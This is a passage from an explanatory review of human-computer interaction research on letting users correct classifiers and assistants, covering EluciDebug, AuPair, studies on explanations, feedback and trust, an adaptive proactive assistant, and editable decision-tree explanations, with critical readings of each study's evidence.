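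Dragging the Hockey bar for "goal" upwards increases p for that word, as if "goal" had occurred more often in hockey messages. If p rises from 1 to 6, the probability of "goal" becomes (6 + 3) ÷ 55, or about 0.16. The probability of "tiger" falls slightly, to 2 ÷ 55, because the total has grown. The system now classifies the message as Hockey, with 55 per cent confidence.

Moving the message to Hockey by hand would also have worked, with a confidence of 58 per cent. But it would have added an occurrence of both words to the Hockey folder. "Tiger" would then favour Baseball by only about two to one, and the next message about the Detroit Tigers, a baseball team, would be more likely to be misfiled. Dragging the bar lets the user tell the classifier that "goal" was the reason.

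If p were fixed, the correction would fade as the folder filled up, since six imaginary occurrences outweigh three real ones but not 300. EluciDebug therefore raises p in proportion to F. Users can also undo as many edits as they like.

### Did editing the reasons help?

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting with ten sorted messages about hockey and baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people saw the explanations and could edit the words. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

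| | Labels only | Explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 6) | 4.3 | 4.8 |

People who used EluciDebug scored 52 per cent higher on understanding than people without it, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much. They did not report a heavier workload. The researchers did not measure trust, so the experiment can't show whether being able to correct the classifier made people trust it more or judge its answers better.

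The 52 per cent should be read with some care, because the EluciDebug group had a panel of important words in front of them during the test of understanding and the other group did not. Participants predicted how a classifier would file new messages and gave the reason. About three-quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, which the panel would have revealed. The test therefore shows that people could use the display, which is valuable, but it is weaker evidence of what they would remember without it.

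Labelling did better when the classifier was not limited to a short list of words. During the study, it used only ten words unless people added more. When the researchers retrained it afterwards on every word in the labelled messages, the classifiers of people who had only labelled reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the EluciDebug group. This comparison left out the word edits, and the labelling-only group had almost four times as many labels. Still, it points to a trade-off, because a list short enough for people to edit may leave out words that would make the classifier more accurate.

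Larger models don't have a short list of weights for users to adjust. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes another method, which turns a user's correction to an explanation into extra training examples. If a user says that Bob's name should not matter, the program can add copies of the message with other names in place of "Bob", all with the same label. These corrections improved a small neural network, but they came from simulated users and were always correct and complete.

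### How much does a user need to know?

Users may need to understand a system before they can correct it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, studied this with AuPair, an internet radio program that chose songs by artists similar to one the user had named. Sixty-two people used it for five days. They could rate songs, say what was wrong with a song (for example, that it was too mellow), or tell a station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in using the program, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs.

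People who had the extra lesson scored higher on questions about how to steer AuPair, on both the first day and the fifth. The others did not significantly improve with use, but their average confidence that they understood the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. Five days of use without an explanation seem to have made them more confident in a poor mental model.

Yet neither the extra lesson nor a better final understanding made people significantly more satisfied with the music. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), but improvement accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction was weaker still (p = 0.053), so the paper's conclusion that improvement predicted satisfaction is too strong. People may also have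 learned more because their adjustments happened to work, which would have encouraged them to keep experimenting.

A short lesson can therefore teach people how a learning system works, but the study does not show that they need the lesson to get music they like. The researchers also did not ask about trust.

### Explanations with and without feedback

EluciDebug's users could both see explanations and edit them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two and also measured trust. In two experiments with 180 people each, participants imagined sorting their boss's email and decided whether a classifier would be worth using. The weaker classifier was 76.5 per cent accurate on test messages and the stronger one 94.4 per cent.

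Each person reviewed 20 of the classifier's decisions. Half saw the classifier's three most influential words highlighted. Within each half, some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the classifier's choice of folder, and some named three words that should have counted. For each of these six groups of about 30 people, the table shows the share who agreed that the classifier would frustrate them and the share who agreed that they would trust it.

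| | Weaker: frustrated | Weaker: would trust | Stronger: would trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, no feedback | 73% | 30% | 73% |
| Explanation, correct the folder | 62% | 38% | 77% |
| Explanation, name the words | 48% | 45% | 83% |
| No explanation, no feedback | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| No explanation, correct the folder | 27% | 73% | 70% |
| No explanation, name the words | 23% | 77% | 63% |

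With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while giving feedback did the opposite. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. The two effects added up, with no significant interaction between them, so the results don't support Smith-Renner and colleagues' expectation that seeing a fault one can't fix is especially annoying. People's comments mostly blamed the classifier's poor choice of words and its mistakes.

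The loss of trust was reasonable, since the explanations revealed a classifier that got a quarter of the messages wrong on a task people found easy. The gain from feedback is harder to judge, because participants may have been rating the better classifier they expected. The researchers reminded them that the feedback would not be applied during the session, but promised to apply it afterwards. When the researchers later applied the feedback, the weaker classifier's accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent with corrected folders and 86.2 per cent with the suggested words, so expecting an improvement had some basis. The stronger classifier gained at most 1.4 percentage points.

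With the stronger classifier, the effect of feedback on trust depended on whether people saw explanations. Trust was highest among people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations, and significantly lower among those who had to name important words without seeing which words the classifier relied on. People asked for detailed corrections may suspect that something is wrong, and they can't tell what it is if they can't see the classifier's reasons.

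Many people also expected the classifier to learn when it did not. Of those who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 53 per cent thought it would now correctly file a message it had previously misfiled. Some believed such programs improve just by running. People who believe this could feel let down by an assistant that was not designed to learn from them.

### An assistant that responds to ratings

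In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a proactive assistant, which offers help without being asked and could adapt to feedback during the session. Thirty-four people read ten illustrated scenes from daily life. After each scene, they rated the assistant's timing, usefulness and respect for their control, among other things, and could write what it should do differently. For one group, the assistant never changed. For another, it adapted after each round of feedback, and for a third, it alternated between adapted and fixed responses. To avoid raising expectations, the researchers told participants only that they were comparing assistant "personalities".

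The adaptive assistant learned without retraining. For each kind of preference, such as timing or tone, the program computed a direction in the model's activations. The method was similar to the sycophancy display's, but it used responses the user had rejected and the user's descriptions of what they wanted. The program then added a multiple of this direction to the activations in later responses. It increased the multiple, up to a limit, when the user repeated a complaint, and reduced it when no recent feedback supported it.

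People with the adaptive assistant gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than people with the fixed one. They said it interrupted them less during focused work and wrote shorter messages after they asked for brevity. Several people with the fixed assistant noticed that their feedback didn't seem to change anything, much as some of CALO's users had felt ignored. Ratings of the alternating assistant generally fell in between, and some people could tell which of its responses reflected their feedback.

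Xuan and colleagues summarise their ratings and interviews by concluding that people value assistants that learn "in a stable and correctable way". The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, too few to establish a difference in trust, and the researchers treat the results as descriptive. Participants also judged imagined situations, where a badly timed interruption did not actually affect them.

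The assistant in Xuan and colleagues' study did not explain what it had learned. People inferred this from its behaviour, so the study is better evidence for responding to feedback than for explaining. Xuan and colleagues recommend that personalisation be "correctable and legible", but they did not test whether making it legible helps. An explanation would be useful when the assistant misinterprets what a user does, for example by treating a suggestion as rejected when the user was too busy to respond.

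### What corrections can cost

A user's correction can make a system worse, as it did when Stumpf and colleagues turned people's comments on email into constraints. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with 43 people, using small neural networks that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. A decision tree explained each network. Some participants could only read the tree, some could rewrite it, and some could rewrite it and ask the program for improvements. The program then changed the network to match the rewritten tree.

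The researchers deliberately created a disagreement by training the network on one part of the data and giving participants a guideline based on another part.

| Accuracy of the final network | Read only | Edited alone | Edited with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the kind of data it had learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| On the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

The same user edits helped or harmed depending on which cases came next. Edits can help when a user's circumstances have changed in a way the assistant has not yet learned. But if the user's own rule is wrong, the assistant will repeat the mistake.

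Editing also made the network easier to predict. With the house-price tree in view, people who had edited it alone predicted the network's output correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people who could only read it. That is partly because they had written the rules themselves. They risk mistaking agreement with the network for accuracy. One participant said, "AI's prediction and my prediction are in line. I can trust AI's prediction." Chen and colleagues did not measure trust with a questionnaire, but trust based on agreement would persist even when the user and the assistant made the same error.

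Corrections take time as well. Editing a tree took about seven minutes alone and about three and a half with help. If recovering from a misfiled message takes two minutes, a seven-minute edit saves time only if it prevents at least four mistakes. That may be worthwhile for a rule that affects hundreds of messages, but the user has to notice the fault first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI agreed with them. EluciDebug's users had half an hour and no other work to do, so their diligence is a poor guide to what people would do with their own email.

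More control does not reliably bring more trust. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compared experts who adjusted a model's training data by hand with experts who used automated corrections. Adjusting by hand produced better models, but the two groups trusted their models about equally, and some in the manual group worried about damaging the data. In *EXMOS* (2024), a related study, healthcare experts reported a higher workload when several kinds of explanation were combined, but their trust did not fall.

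Correcting errors may even make a system look worse than it is. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who corrected an object detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The team extended the experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), in which 107 people checked a face detector that was right 80 per cent of the time throughout. Those who redrew its boxes had a more negative view of how it had changed than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower.

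The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them. They found no such effect when people edited the words behind a text classifier's decision, perhaps because choosing words is partly a matter of opinion and feels less like fixing a mistake. If so, correcting the reasons for a decision may reduce trust less than correcting the output, but the face and text tasks also differ in other ways.

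Telling people that the face detector was learning from their feedback made no significant difference to their trust. Users may need to see the effect of their corrections, and a sensible response to one correction is often small. Suppose the user with the misfiled hockey message drags the bar for "goal" only a little, so that p rises from 1 to 3. The classifier's confidence in Baseball falls from 60 to 52 per cent, but the message stays in that folder, so an interface that showed only folders would seem to have ignored the correction. EluciDebug's arrows let the user see that the correction had an effect and decide whether to increase it or undo it.
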